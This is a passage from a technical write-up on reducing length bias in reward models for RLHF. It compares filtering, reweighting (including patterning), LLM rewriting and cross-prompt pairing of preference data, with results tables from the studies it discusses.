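The policy results are also poor. On WebGPT the answers were much shorter than under standard PPO, though still 41% longer than the starting model's. But the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one, while the starting model won 42% without any PPO. Both win rates were the same on Stack. On RLCD the new policy matched the standard one, but its answers were no shorter.

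Some of the lost accuracy may come from training on fewer pairs, rather than from which pairs the filter removed. Singhal and colleagues don't report a reward model trained on a random half of the data, which would show this effect. Their test pairs may also account for some of the loss, because they had the original length imbalance, which favours models that rely on length.

A further experiment suggests why length bias survived. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easiest pairs from RLCD, the score differences on the remaining pairs clustered more tightly around zero, as they had on WebGPT, where length bias was strongest. This could happen if many of the removed pairs were easy because one answer was clearly better. The standard RLCD reward model beat the length heuristic by 17 points, so it had learned much more than length. Removing the pairs from which it learned those other features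 could leave it more dependent on length.

Selecting difficult pairs can still be useful for other purposes. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measured how much more a DPO-trained model favoured each response than the same model had before DPO. They kept the 10% of pairs in which the chosen response had the smallest lead on this measure, including pairs where it trailed. They then trained reward models from Gemma-2-2b-it on different selections from Skywork and tested them on RewardBench:

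| Training pairs | Share of data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest lead | 10% | 75.9% |
| Longest pairs | 10% | 73.0% |
| Random | 10% | 71.9% |
| All | 100% | 78.1% |

The selection on length alone tested whether the method worked only because it favoured long responses. Length accounts for at most 1.1 of the 4.0 points gained over random selection. But this baseline picks the longest pairs, however much their two responses differ in length, so it doesn't test length matching. Rejected responses were on average 14% longer than chosen ones both before and after the difficulty-based selection. Qi and colleagues don't report a reward-length correlation, so the method's effect on length bias is unknown.

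Any filter based on a model's confidence should use its predictions on pairs it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, the model may be confident only because it has memorised the label. A developer can divide the prompts into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

Keeping too little of the data is also risky. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, the three methods that ranked pairs by estimated value gave test losses between 1.02 and 1.76 when they kept 10% of the data, well above the 0.69 that results from giving both responses in every pair the same score. When they kept 90%, the losses were between 0.62 and 0.64. The study doesn't establish whether the length skew in the selected pairs contributed to the high losses.

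### Checking what the filter discards

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example in which the longer answer should win because it is more cautious, while the shorter one omits a critical caveat. Length matching discards this pair if the lengths differ enough. A confidence filter is even more likely to discard it, because the chosen answer is both longer and better, which makes the label easy to predict.

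Wang and colleagues found 2,112 such pairs in Skywork in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was a full answer with at least twice as many words. Their reweighting, which aimed to reduce the effect of length and formatting, gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. It also reversed the labels of 27% of them.

On harmless requests that sound alarming, the resulting reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons fell by 44.1 points, from 96.3% to 52.2%. When Wang and colleagues set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, and the improvement on the Hard comparisons remained. Reversing labels does more harm than discarding pairs, so a filter might cause less damage. But the experiment shows that a reward model can depend heavily on less than 3% of its training pairs.

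Length matching would discard nearly all of these pairs, but they would be easy to miss in a random check, since a sample of 200 discarded Skywork pairs would contain only about seven. Sampling separately by prompt type and size of length difference, and searching for known patterns, is better. Wang and colleagues found the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot help".

Reviewers should see the two responses in random order and without the label, then decide which is better and whether the extra text in the longer one contains anything the prompt calls for. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in language models used as judges, uses two kinds of pairs that could also test the reviewers. In expansion pairs, the longer version adds elaboration but no new facts, and in truncation pairs, the shorter version is a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. Including a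 few of each in the sample would show whether reviewers can tell padding from content. Three of the language models in the study preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of truncation pairs, but they also tended to prefer the padded answers, so a language model shouldn't do this check alone.

The check should cover the retained pairs too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating data for a series of reward models, measures how often people agreed with a filter's decisions, both for pairs it kept and for pairs whose labels it reversed. With an older reward model as the filter, people agreed with 69% of the kept labels but only 57% of the reversed ones. With two better reward models combined, agreement rose to 86% for kept labels and 92% for reversed ones.

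A sample of 200 pairs is enough for a rough estimate. If the longer answer won because of its content in 30% of them, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. At the Skywork threshold of 30 words, 30% of the discarded pairs would be about 17,200, slightly more than the filter keeps in total. If these pairs fall into a few recognisable groups, such as full answers paired with refusals, the developer can exempt those groups from the filter. If they are spread across the dataset, a looser threshold or ordinary balancing would preserve more of them.

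## Weighting pairs instead of discarding them

Balancing and filtering both throw labels away. A developer can instead keep every pair and change how much each one counts, so that pairs from the larger side of a length bin count for less and pairs from the smaller side count for more. The training loss becomes a weighted average of the losses ℓ_i on the individual pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

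The weights can come from a simple count or from an expensive estimate of how each pair affects the trained model.

### Inverse-frequency weights

In a bin with L longer-chosen and S shorter-chosen pairs, the weights are

$$w_{\text{longer}} = \frac{L+S}{2L}, \qquad w_{\text{shorter}} = \frac{L+S}{2S}$$

Both sides then have the same total weight, (L + S)/2. With 1,700 longer-chosen and 600 shorter-chosen pairs, the weights are 0.68 and 1.92, and each side totals 1,150. Pairs with equally long responses keep a weight of 1. To give longer-chosen pairs a share t of the bin's weight instead of half, the developer multiplies their weight by 2t and the weight of shorter-chosen pairs by 2(1 − t).

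The average weight in every bin is 1, so pairs with large length differences keep their original share of the training signal. Discarding pairs within bins reduces that share.

On average, weighting pairs changes the odds that the longer response wins just as discarding them does, so it can create the same bias against length when the longer answers were better.

### How much data the weights leave

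Unequal weights make the data less informative, because the result depends more on a few pairs. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted measurements whose average would be as precise as the weighted average. It equals the full number of samples when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight dominates (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025).

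For the dataset of 10,000 pairs used earlier to illustrate balancing, the results are:

| Length difference | Longer-chosen / shorter-chosen | Weights | Effective pairs | Pairs kept by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,900 / 2,100 | 1.05 / 0.95 | 3,990 | 3,800 |
| Medium | 2,400 / 1,300 | 0.77 / 1.42 | 3,373 | 2,600 |
| Large | 1,700 / 600 | 0.68 / 1.92 | 1,774 | 1,200 |
| All | 6,000 / 4,000 | | about 9,050 | 7,600 |

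The total is slightly below the sum of the rows because the last bin keeps its full share of the weight despite its smaller effective sample.

If the longer response wins a share h of a bin's pairs, weighting leaves an effective sample size of 4h(1 − h) times the number of pairs in the bin. Discarding leaves 2(1 − h) times that number when h is above one half. When h is 60%, weighting keeps 96% and discarding keeps 80%. When h is 90%, they keep 36% and 20%. Weighting always keeps more, but it can't make up for a lack of pairs where the shorter response was chosen, because the bin's effective size stays below four times the number of those pairs.

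Discarding pairs is one way of applying weights. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) describes rejection sampling, which keeps each sample with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. If the largest weight is taken within each length bin, this gives nearly the same result as the balancing algorithm. If it is taken over the whole dataset, the result matches the stricter version, which preserves the mix of length differences and keeps about 5,200 pairs. The 5,200 is the fairer figure to compare with the 9,050, because inverse-frequency weights also preserve the mix.

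These figures are approximate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that deriving the formula takes so many assumptions that it is hard to call the result even a reasonable approximation. The paper is about estimating averages from simulated samples, and the assumptions fit reward model training even less well. The formula is good enough to compare two weighting schemes on the same pairs, but it doesn't predict the reward model's accuracy.

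### Large weights in sparse bins

Suppose the same dataset has one more bin, for very large length differences, with 60 longer-chosen pairs and one shorter-chosen pair. The shorter-chosen pair gets a weight of 30.5, as much as the other 60 together. If its label is wrong, half of the bin's training signal is wrong. Adding these 61 pairs lowers the effective sample size of the whole dataset from about 9,050 to 8,440. If the bin had no shorter-chosen pair, the formula would divide by zero.

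Merging neighbouring bins helps, as it does with discarding. A developer can also cap the weights, at 5 for example, but the capped bins then stay unbalanced. Another solution is to weight each pair by the share of pairs on the opposite side:

$$w_{\text{longer}} = \frac{2S}{L+S}, \qquad w_{\text{shorter}} = \frac{2L}{L+S}$$

Statisticians call these overlap weights. The two sides still balance, no weight exceeds 2, and a bin with pairs on only one side gets zero weight. In the sparse bin, the single shorter-chosen pair gets a weight of 1.97, and the other 60 pairs have a combined weight of 1.97. With these weights, the original three bins have an effective size of about 9,140. Overlap weights still shift the data away from pairs with large length differences, though less than discarding does. Those pairs fall from 23% of the total weight to 19%.

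### Weights and long training

Weights matter less the longer a network trains on the same examples. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough epochs, most ratios up to 256 to 1 gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small image collection and found the same pattern.

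A large network can eventually fit every training label. The loss on each example then approaches zero, so multiplying it by a weight changes little. For one simple type of classifier, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* shows that weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution. Discarding examples does change the solution, because the network no longer has to fit them. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) therefore recommends discarding for large models and weighting for models too small to fit all the data, where weighting is statistically more efficient.

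Heavy weights can also become harmful when training runs long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image and text classifiers with weights that balanced the classes. On the two datasets with the largest imbalances, 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1, accuracy on the worst-performing group collapsed as training went on. They believe the networks overfitted the few heavily weighted examples. They had deliberately trained for longer than usual, and stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse.

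Neither problem should be severe for reward models, because they train briefly. A developer who trains for longer can combine the two methods, as LaBonte and colleagues did by discarding part of the larger class and then sampling the smaller one more often. The combination beat either method alone on two of three datasets. In the bin with 1,700 and 600 pairs, discarding 500 longer-chosen pairs would leave a ratio of 2 to 1 and weights of 0.75 and 1.5. The effective size would be 1,600, compared with 1,200 for full discarding and 1,774 for full weighting.

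### Learning the weights from a target set

Inverse-frequency weighting gives the same weight to all pairs on one side of a bin, whether the longer answer won through padding or content. Learned weights can differ between these two cases. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes a method that starts by giving every pair a weight of 1 and training a reward model. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the model's loss on a trusted set of target pairs, adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

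The training data were 155,577 votes from a chatbot comparison site, and the target was science, mathematics and coding pairs. The learned weights reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best filter, which kept the 90% of pairs with the highest estimated value. This is evidence for weighting in reward models specifically, and after only one epoch of training. But the two methods also estimate the value of a pair differently, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping all the data.

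The method could reduce length bias if the target pairs were length-balanced, though the study didn't test this. It can also overfit a small target set. In one experiment with 3,000 target pairs, this happened after the first few adjustments had improved the test loss.

### Patterning: from a target to weights

Patterning works backward from a desired change in a model's benchmark results to a weight for each training pair. Wang and colleagues used it to reduce style bias in a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They defined the desired change using RM-Bench, where a preference for long, formatted text helps on the Easy comparisons and hurts on the Hard ones.

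They first trained an ordinary reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs. Next they estimated how its loss on each RM-Bench split would respond if a given training pair counted slightly more. Retraining the model once per pair would be far too expensive. Instead, they sampled many slightly different versions of the trained network by adding noise to further training steps while holding the network near its starting point. For each version they recorded the loss on the training pairs and on the three splits. The estimate for split i and pair j, called a susceptibility, is

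$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where φ_i is the loss on the split, ℓ_j the loss on the pair and L the average training loss. The covariance runs over the sampled versions. Giving a pair more weight favours the versions that have a low loss on it. If those versions also tend to have a low loss on Hard, the extra weight should reduce the Hard loss, and the susceptibility is negative.

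The target dμ lists the desired changes in loss. Wang and colleagues chose (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, so they asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on the other two. The weights are

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\chi_j^{\top}\,(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}\,d\mu$$

Here χ_j holds the susceptibilities of pair j, and α, set to 250, controls the strength. Many sets of weights would produce the same change in the losses, and this formula picks the one closest to equal weights.

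In a toy example with three pairs and two splits, extra weight on pair A lowers the Easy loss by 1 and raises the Hard loss by 1, as a pair that trains the model to prefer length would. Extra weight on pair B does the opposite. Extra weight on pair C lowers both losses by 1, because the model learns something about content from it. For a target of +1 on Easy and −1 on Hard, with α = 1, the formula gives A a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 1.5. It leaves C at 1, even though C lowers the Easy loss.

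In the real data, 5.3% of the weights were negative. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and used the absolute value of the weight, a step they call a heuristic. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

The theory behind the formula holds only for small changes to the weights, and these changes were large. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.56 around a mean of 0.97, which reduces the effective sample size to roughly three quarters of the data. The calculation gives a direction for changing the weights, but the size of the change has to be determined by experiment.

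### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs. The milder target is (4, −1, −2) with α = 100. The detailed target has separate goals for five types of prompt.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average of the three | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, main target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
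| Patterning, milder target | 80.8% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 67.4% | 77.2% |
| Patterning, detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4. The model relied less on style but didn't get better at judging content, since accuracy on Normal, where both responses have the same style, fell by 1.5 points. With the milder target, Hard accuracy rose by 9.2 points with no clear loss on RewardBench 2, so it looks like the better choice for most purposes.

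RM-Bench was used both to set the target and to test the results, so the gains on it partly reflect fitting to the benchmark. The results for the detailed target support this reading. It produced the best RM-Bench average but the worst RewardBench 2 score, 4.3 points below the baseline, and it reversed 18.1% of the labels.

The averages also hide large differences between types of prompt. These are the results for the main target, before and after patterning:

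| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The gap between Easy and Hard disappeared in chat but stayed at 44 points in code, perhaps because RM-Bench's code answers differ much less in length than its chat answers. For harmless requests that sound alarming, the bias reversed, and the model did far better when the correct response was the shorter or plainer one.

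### Weighting by length alone

The patterning weights tended to be lower for pairs whose chosen response was longer, but the correlation with the difference in words was only −0.23. Wang and colleagues tested whether length alone could produce the same result. They standardised the word difference of each pair to a value ζ, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set the weight to

$$\rho^{\text{len}} = 0.966 - \frac{0.563}{0.228}\,\zeta \approx 0.97 - 2.47\,\zeta$$

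The constants are the mean and standard deviation of the patterning weights and the size of their correlation with length. Pairs more than one standard deviation from the mean kept a weight of 1. The results come from a single run, with the equal-weight and patterned models from the same experiment for comparison:

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
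| Patterning, main target | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Length-only weighting raised Hard accuracy by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3, Normal by 3.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. The model had gone from scoring long, formatted text higher to scoring short, plain text higher.

This overshoot is unsurprising given the formula, because the weight becomes negative once ζ passes 0.39 and reaches −1.5 at one standard deviation. If the word differences followed a normal distribution, about 19% of all pairs would get a negative weight. The label-swapping rule then trains the model to prefer the shorter response in those pairs, whichever one the annotator chose.

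So the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary length weighting. Inverse-frequency weights are never negative, and in the 10,000-pair example they stay between 0.68 and 1.92. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the length-only weights, and they say a different setting might give a stable trade-off. They were testing whether a trivial length correction could match patterning, and at this strength it doesn't. A fairer comparison would reduce the strength until both methods gained equally on Hard, then compare the losses elsewhere.

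### The damage to harmless requests

After patterning with the main target, the reward model's Easy accuracy was close to chance on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The model scored a short refusal above a full, correct answer almost half the time, so a policy trained against it could learn to refuse harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to the 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. Of these, 1,956 come from WildGuard, one of the seven sources of the Skywork data, and all but one of those concern harmless prompts. Other pairs with a chosen response more than twice as long had an average weight of 0.56, which suggests that length explains roughly 60% of the reduction in the refusal pairs' weights and that the rest is specific to refusals.

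Resetting these weights to 1 restored most of the lost Easy accuracy on the harmless requests. Normal accuracy also rose, from 75.4% to 87.7%, but remained 4.5 points below the unweighted model. Across all prompts, the reset increased the gain on Hard from 14.2 to 14.6 points and left the loss on RewardBench 2 at 1.4 points.

The detailed target avoided most of the damage without a reset because it set a separate goal for these prompts. Their Easy accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but the loss on RewardBench 2 was three times as large, so resetting a small, recognisable group of pairs was the better fix here.

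Inverse-frequency weights would reduce the influence of the same pairs but would not reverse any labels. Giving harmless requests their own bins doesn't help, because a full answer beats a refusal in almost all of these pairs. The few exceptions, some of them probably labelling errors, would get very large weights. It is safer to keep the weights of all such pairs at 1.

### Cost and reuse

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target needs another full training run. Inverse-frequency weights need only the length counts from the audit.

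Reusing the weights spreads the cost. Wang and colleagues applied the ones from Gemma 2 9B, unchanged, to three other models trained on the same pairs:

| Reward model built on | Change on Easy | Change on Hard | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models, but hardly at all on Llama, where the gain on Hard was less than two standard errors. The unweighted Llama model had a similar gap between Easy and Hard, so it did have a bias to correct. The weights evidently depend on how Gemma models learn from these pairs as well as on the pairs themselves. A developer who borrows patterning weights from another model family should expect to recheck them and may have to recompute them.

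## Adding pairs in which length carries no information

Discarding and weighting can only use comparisons that annotators have already made. In most of those pairs, the two responses differ in both length and quality, so it is hard to tell which difference decided the label. A developer can add pairs that separate length from quality. In a same-content pair, the responses say the same thing at different lengths, so quality stays fixed. In a same-length pair, the responses are about equally long but one is better, so only quality can explain the label.

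Same-length pairs, like all length-matched data, do not determine how length affects the reward. Same-content pairs correct that effect but contain no information about what makes an answer good, which the same-length pairs provide.

### How ties reduce the weight on length

A same-content pair is a tie, so training should favour neither response. The usual method is to label each response the winner half the time, either by including the pair twice with opposite labels or by flipping a coin for each pair. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

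$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart, so it falls only as the scores move closer together.

Ties avoid the overcorrection that balancing can cause. Length can gain weight because winners are longer on average or because longer answers tend to be better, and ties add to neither effect. They raise only S_ℓℓ, which is in the denominator of the earlier formula for the length weight, so the weight shrinks towards zero without changing sign. If winners in the earlier two-feature example were longer by 0.3 on average, the length weight would be 0.33, and adding one tie per original pair, with length differences of the same typical size, would lower it to 0.16. If winners were longer by 0.15, the weight would already be zero and ties would leave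 it there, while balancing would push it to −0.33.

The main argument for adding data instead of removing it is that the developer doesn't need to know how much of the imbalance comes from quality. But a reward model that can't detect quality may be using length as a rough substitute, and ties weaken that substitute without providing a better one.

A padded answer and its original may not be equally good, because people mildly dislike padding. If 60% of readers prefer the concise version, the developer can label it the winner 60% of the time, which trains the model towards scoring it 0.41 points higher instead of scoring the two equally.

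### Rewriting responses with a language model

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made both kinds of variation by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing responses. They started with a public mixture of 699,000 preference pairs and sorted the responses into five length bins: up to 41 tokens, 41 to 98, 98 to 204, 204 to 377, and over 377. They kept pairs whose chosen response was in a longer bin than the rejected one, removed pairs whose responses were four bins apart, and randomly sampled 50,000 of the remaining 225,358.

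For the same-content versions, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the text to match the length bin of the competing response. It added or removed filler, redundant phrases and repetition, paraphrased the text, or changed its format. For the same-length versions, it removed details, replaced facts, added examples or turned figurative language into literal statements. This produced 474,000 same-content and 471,000 same-length rewrites, or about 19 for every original pair. A classifier that judged whether two texts had the same content then removed about 1% or less of each group.

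Kim and colleagues next looked for pairs in which length had decided the outcome. They scored the responses with a reference model instead of using the annotators' labels. Suppose the model prefers a long response A to a short response B. The preference flips if B beats a shortened version of A, or if a lengthened version of B beats A. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flipped, as happened in 23,651 of the 49,861 pairs (47%).

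Each flip in these pairs became a training pair, with the new winner as the chosen response. Kim and colleagues added the corresponding same-length rewrites, labelling each original response as better than its rewrite. Removing duplicates left 412,286 training pairs.

One of their examples starts from a 49-word answer about a musician. It confirms that a record was his fourth studio album, names *The Stranger* and *River of Dreams* as other successes, and says that he has been active since the 1970s. Suppose this answer lost to a longer one. The padded version begins "You're absolutely right, it is indeed true that it was his", and continues with similar filler. If the reference model prefers the padded version to the longer answer, the padded version becomes the chosen response in a new pair, with the longer answer as the rejected one.

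For the same-length pair, GPT-4o-mini changed facts in the original answer. It changed the record to the musician's fifth album, the other two albums to *Glass Houses* and *My Lives*, and the start of his career to the 1980s. Training then teaches the reward model to prefer the original answer to the altered one.

In both training pairs, the two responses have about the same length. Kim and colleagues use the same-content rewrites to detect bias and to align lengths, but they never train on an answer and its padded version as a tie. Like length-matched data, their pairs therefore don't directly correct a preference for length that the model already has. They argue that repeated training on such pairs gradually makes the model less sensitive to length, which can happen, but the loss doesn't require it.

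### What the rewritten pairs achieved

Kim and colleagues tested reward models built on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model. The last column of the table gives accuracy on pairs from a chatbot comparison site in which voters chose the response that was shorter by at least two length bins. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Reward model | RewardBench, chat | RewardBench, average | Pairs with a much shorter winner |
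|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 71.8% | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.9% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| Existing model, all weights retrained on the new pairs | 49.1% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Existing model, small added component trained on the new pairs | 73.2% | 49.7% | 24.8% |
| Language model trained on the new pairs | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The reduction in length bias is convincing, because accuracy on pairs with a much shorter preferred response doubled when they retrained the whole existing model. But the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, and its scores in the other three RewardBench categories also ended up within three points of 50%, nearly the same as choosing at random. The averages hardly changed because the existing model was already at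 chance overall, so they aren't evidence that the retrained model kept its ability to judge quality.

The results were more favourable for the policies, which Kim and colleagues trained with PPO and compared with Llama-2-7B-chat. The policy trained against the existing reward model won 28.5% of comparisons. The two trained against the new reward models won 30.7% and 32.6%, with answers little more than half as long. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rates were 19.0% for the first policy and 36.1% and 37.2% for the other two.

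The drop in response length is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain in unadjusted win rate is less certain, because the starting model's win rate ranged from 21.7% to 31.6% over three runs. Short answers alone don't explain the result, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote answers of similar length and had a win rate of only 11.3%. But that policy came from a different PPO setup, which may account for some of the difference.

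### Where rewriting goes wrong

A rewriting model doesn't always follow its instructions, and some instructions don't produce the pair the developer wants. In the musician example, one same-length rewrite added two hit singles to the answer. Readers may well find that version more informative, but the original is labeled as better. In the prompt for removing essential details, the sample rewrite of a sentence about a smartphone still mentions the launch date, testing, camera and processor, so it is close to a paraphrase. A reward model trained on such a pair is trained to prefer one of two nearly equivalent sentences.

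The classifier is a weak safeguard against these failures. Kim and colleagues trained it on the same rewrites it later screened, and took its labels from the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini. It could therefore learn to detect which instruction GPT-4o-mini had received, even when the rewrite hadn't followed it. The low rejection rate may reflect this circularity as much as the quality of the rewrites.

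The bins are also wide. Responses of 98 and 200 tokens count as equally long, and the last bin runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens. Training on a same-length pair can therefore still teach the reward model to reward or penalise length. Measuring the length-heuristic accuracy of the added pairs would reveal any consistent imbalance.

The rewriting model's style can become a new cue. In all the same-length pairs, about half of the training data, the chosen response is an original and the rejected one is a rewrite by GPT-4o-mini. A reward model could label all these pairs correctly by recognising GPT-4o-mini's phrasing, without using the facts in the responses. This would not help on a benchmark where neither response is a rewrite, which may be one reason for the results near 50%. Another possible reason is that Kim and colleagues appear to have trained only on the new pairs, without the original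 labelled ones.

Ties largely avoid the style problem, because the rewrite wins half the time. For pairs with a definite winner, the developer can rewrite both responses so that they have the same style. Using several rewriting models also helps. To check for the problem, the developer can compare original answers with careful paraphrases of the same length. If the reward model scores the original higher in much more than half of these pairs, it has probably learned to detect rewrites.

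The labels need checking as well. Kim and colleagues drew only pairs in which the annotator had chosen the longer response. When the reference model also preferred that response but switched to the other one after the rewrite, the new label contradicted the annotator's choice. The new label is right if length had swayed the annotator, but wrong if the longer response was better and lost something in the rewrite. The reference model's preferences are also doubtful, because the paper identifies it only as OpenLLaMA-3B, a general language model and not a reward model.

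### Checking that a rewrite preserved quality

The best check depends on the task. For mathematics, the final answer must stay the same and the added steps must be correct. For code, both versions should pass the same tests. For factual answers, a script can compare the names, dates and numbers in the two versions, which would catch the change from a fourth album to a fifth. The script would miss a lost caveat, so a language model can also list the claims in each version and look for any that appear in only one. This model should be different from the one that wrote the rewrites.

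People should then judge a sample without knowing which version is the original. They should say whether either version contains something useful that the other lacks, and which one they would rather receive. The first answer is used to identify failed rewrites. The second is used to set the label, since a consistent preference for the concise version means that the pair isn't an exact tie. With 200 rewrites, a failure rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to fix the prompt.

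It helps to report failures separately for lengthening and shortening. A model can lengthen an answer by repeating itself, but it can't halve a dense answer without leaving something out. If shortening fails more often, the developer can make most tied pairs by padding concise answers. The data should also include useful kinds of extra length, such as a worked example, or the reward model may learn only to ignore repetition.

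### Pairing responses across prompts

A much cheaper approach reuses responses from the dataset. Singhal and colleagues took a prompt and its rejected response, and paired that response with a chosen response to some other, randomly selected prompt. They labelled the on-topic response as the winner. For example, a mediocre answer about why adults don't fall out of bed beats an excellent one about magnets if the question was about beds. Adding 25% more data in this way gave the following results:

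| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 62.5% | 70% → 72.6% | 80% → 80% |
| Reward-length correlation | 0.72 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.37 | 0.67 → 0.43 |
| Mean response length of the policy (tokens) | 230 → 139 | 257 → 256 | 94 → 112 |
| Win rate of the new policy over the standard one | 49% | 58% | 44% |

Random pairing was the only change to the reward model's training that didn't lower accuracy on any of the three collections. The gain on Stack is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the gain on WebGPT is within the margin of error for its 1,600 test pairs. Adding 50% more data gave a similar pattern.

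The added pairs seem to help in more than one way, although Singhal and colleagues didn't design the method to target length. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so when a rejected response is labeled better than a response chosen for another prompt, it will often be the shorter one. This offsets only a little of the original imbalance. Even if the added WebGPT pairs favored shorter responses as strongly as the original pairs favor longer ones, the length-heuristic accuracy would only fall from 55.7% to 53.4%.

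A more important reason may be that the new pairs give the model another feature to learn, which is relevance. Answers to different questions can differ greatly in length, but relevance predicts the winner much better than length does. When Singhal and colleagues examined training on WebGPT, the added pairs formed a separate group that the model labelled correctly with high confidence. Its predictions on more of the original pairs also moved towards being confident and correct. This fits their view that reward models rely on length when other features are hard to learn.

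The policy results are mixed. On WebGPT, answers became 40% shorter than under standard PPO with almost no change in quality, though they were still longer than the starting model's 100 tokens. On Stack, the new policy won clearly at the same length. On RLCD, the correlation had fallen by a third, but the new policy's answers became longer and lost more often, so a lower correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

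### RRM and its neutral pairs

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends pairing across prompts to every combination. It shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each prompt six responses, two of its own and four from two other prompts. These form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight, an on-topic response is preferred to an off-topic one. The remaining six are neutral pairs of off-topic responses, with a target probability of 50%.

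Length, formatting and stock phrases are properties of the responses alone, while quality depends on the prompt. If the same two responses are paired with an unrelated prompt, the model should have no preference between them. Training on these neutral pairs therefore discourages any preference that ignores the prompt, without requiring the developer to list the features to remove.

Adding all 14 new pairs for each original pair would multiply the size of the dataset by 15, and most of the new pairs would be too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary model on the 700,000 original pairs, then used it to score a random half of the new ones. They kept a new pair only if the predicted probability differed from its target by at least 0.2. With the original pairs included, this gave 2.4 million training pairs, so about 35% of the scored pairs were kept. In the original data,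 the longer response won about 60% of the time. The new mixture was much more balanced within each length bin.

Liu and colleagues tested a model built on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better. Adding the pairs raised its RewardBench average from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat pairs and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. They suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by features unrelated to the prompt, so there is less to gain there.

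The effect on selected and generated answers was larger. These results are for AlpacaEval 2, where the comparison answers come from GPT-4:

| | Mean length (characters) | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, standard | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Best of 64, RRM | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| DPO, standard | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| DPO, ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
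| DPO, RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
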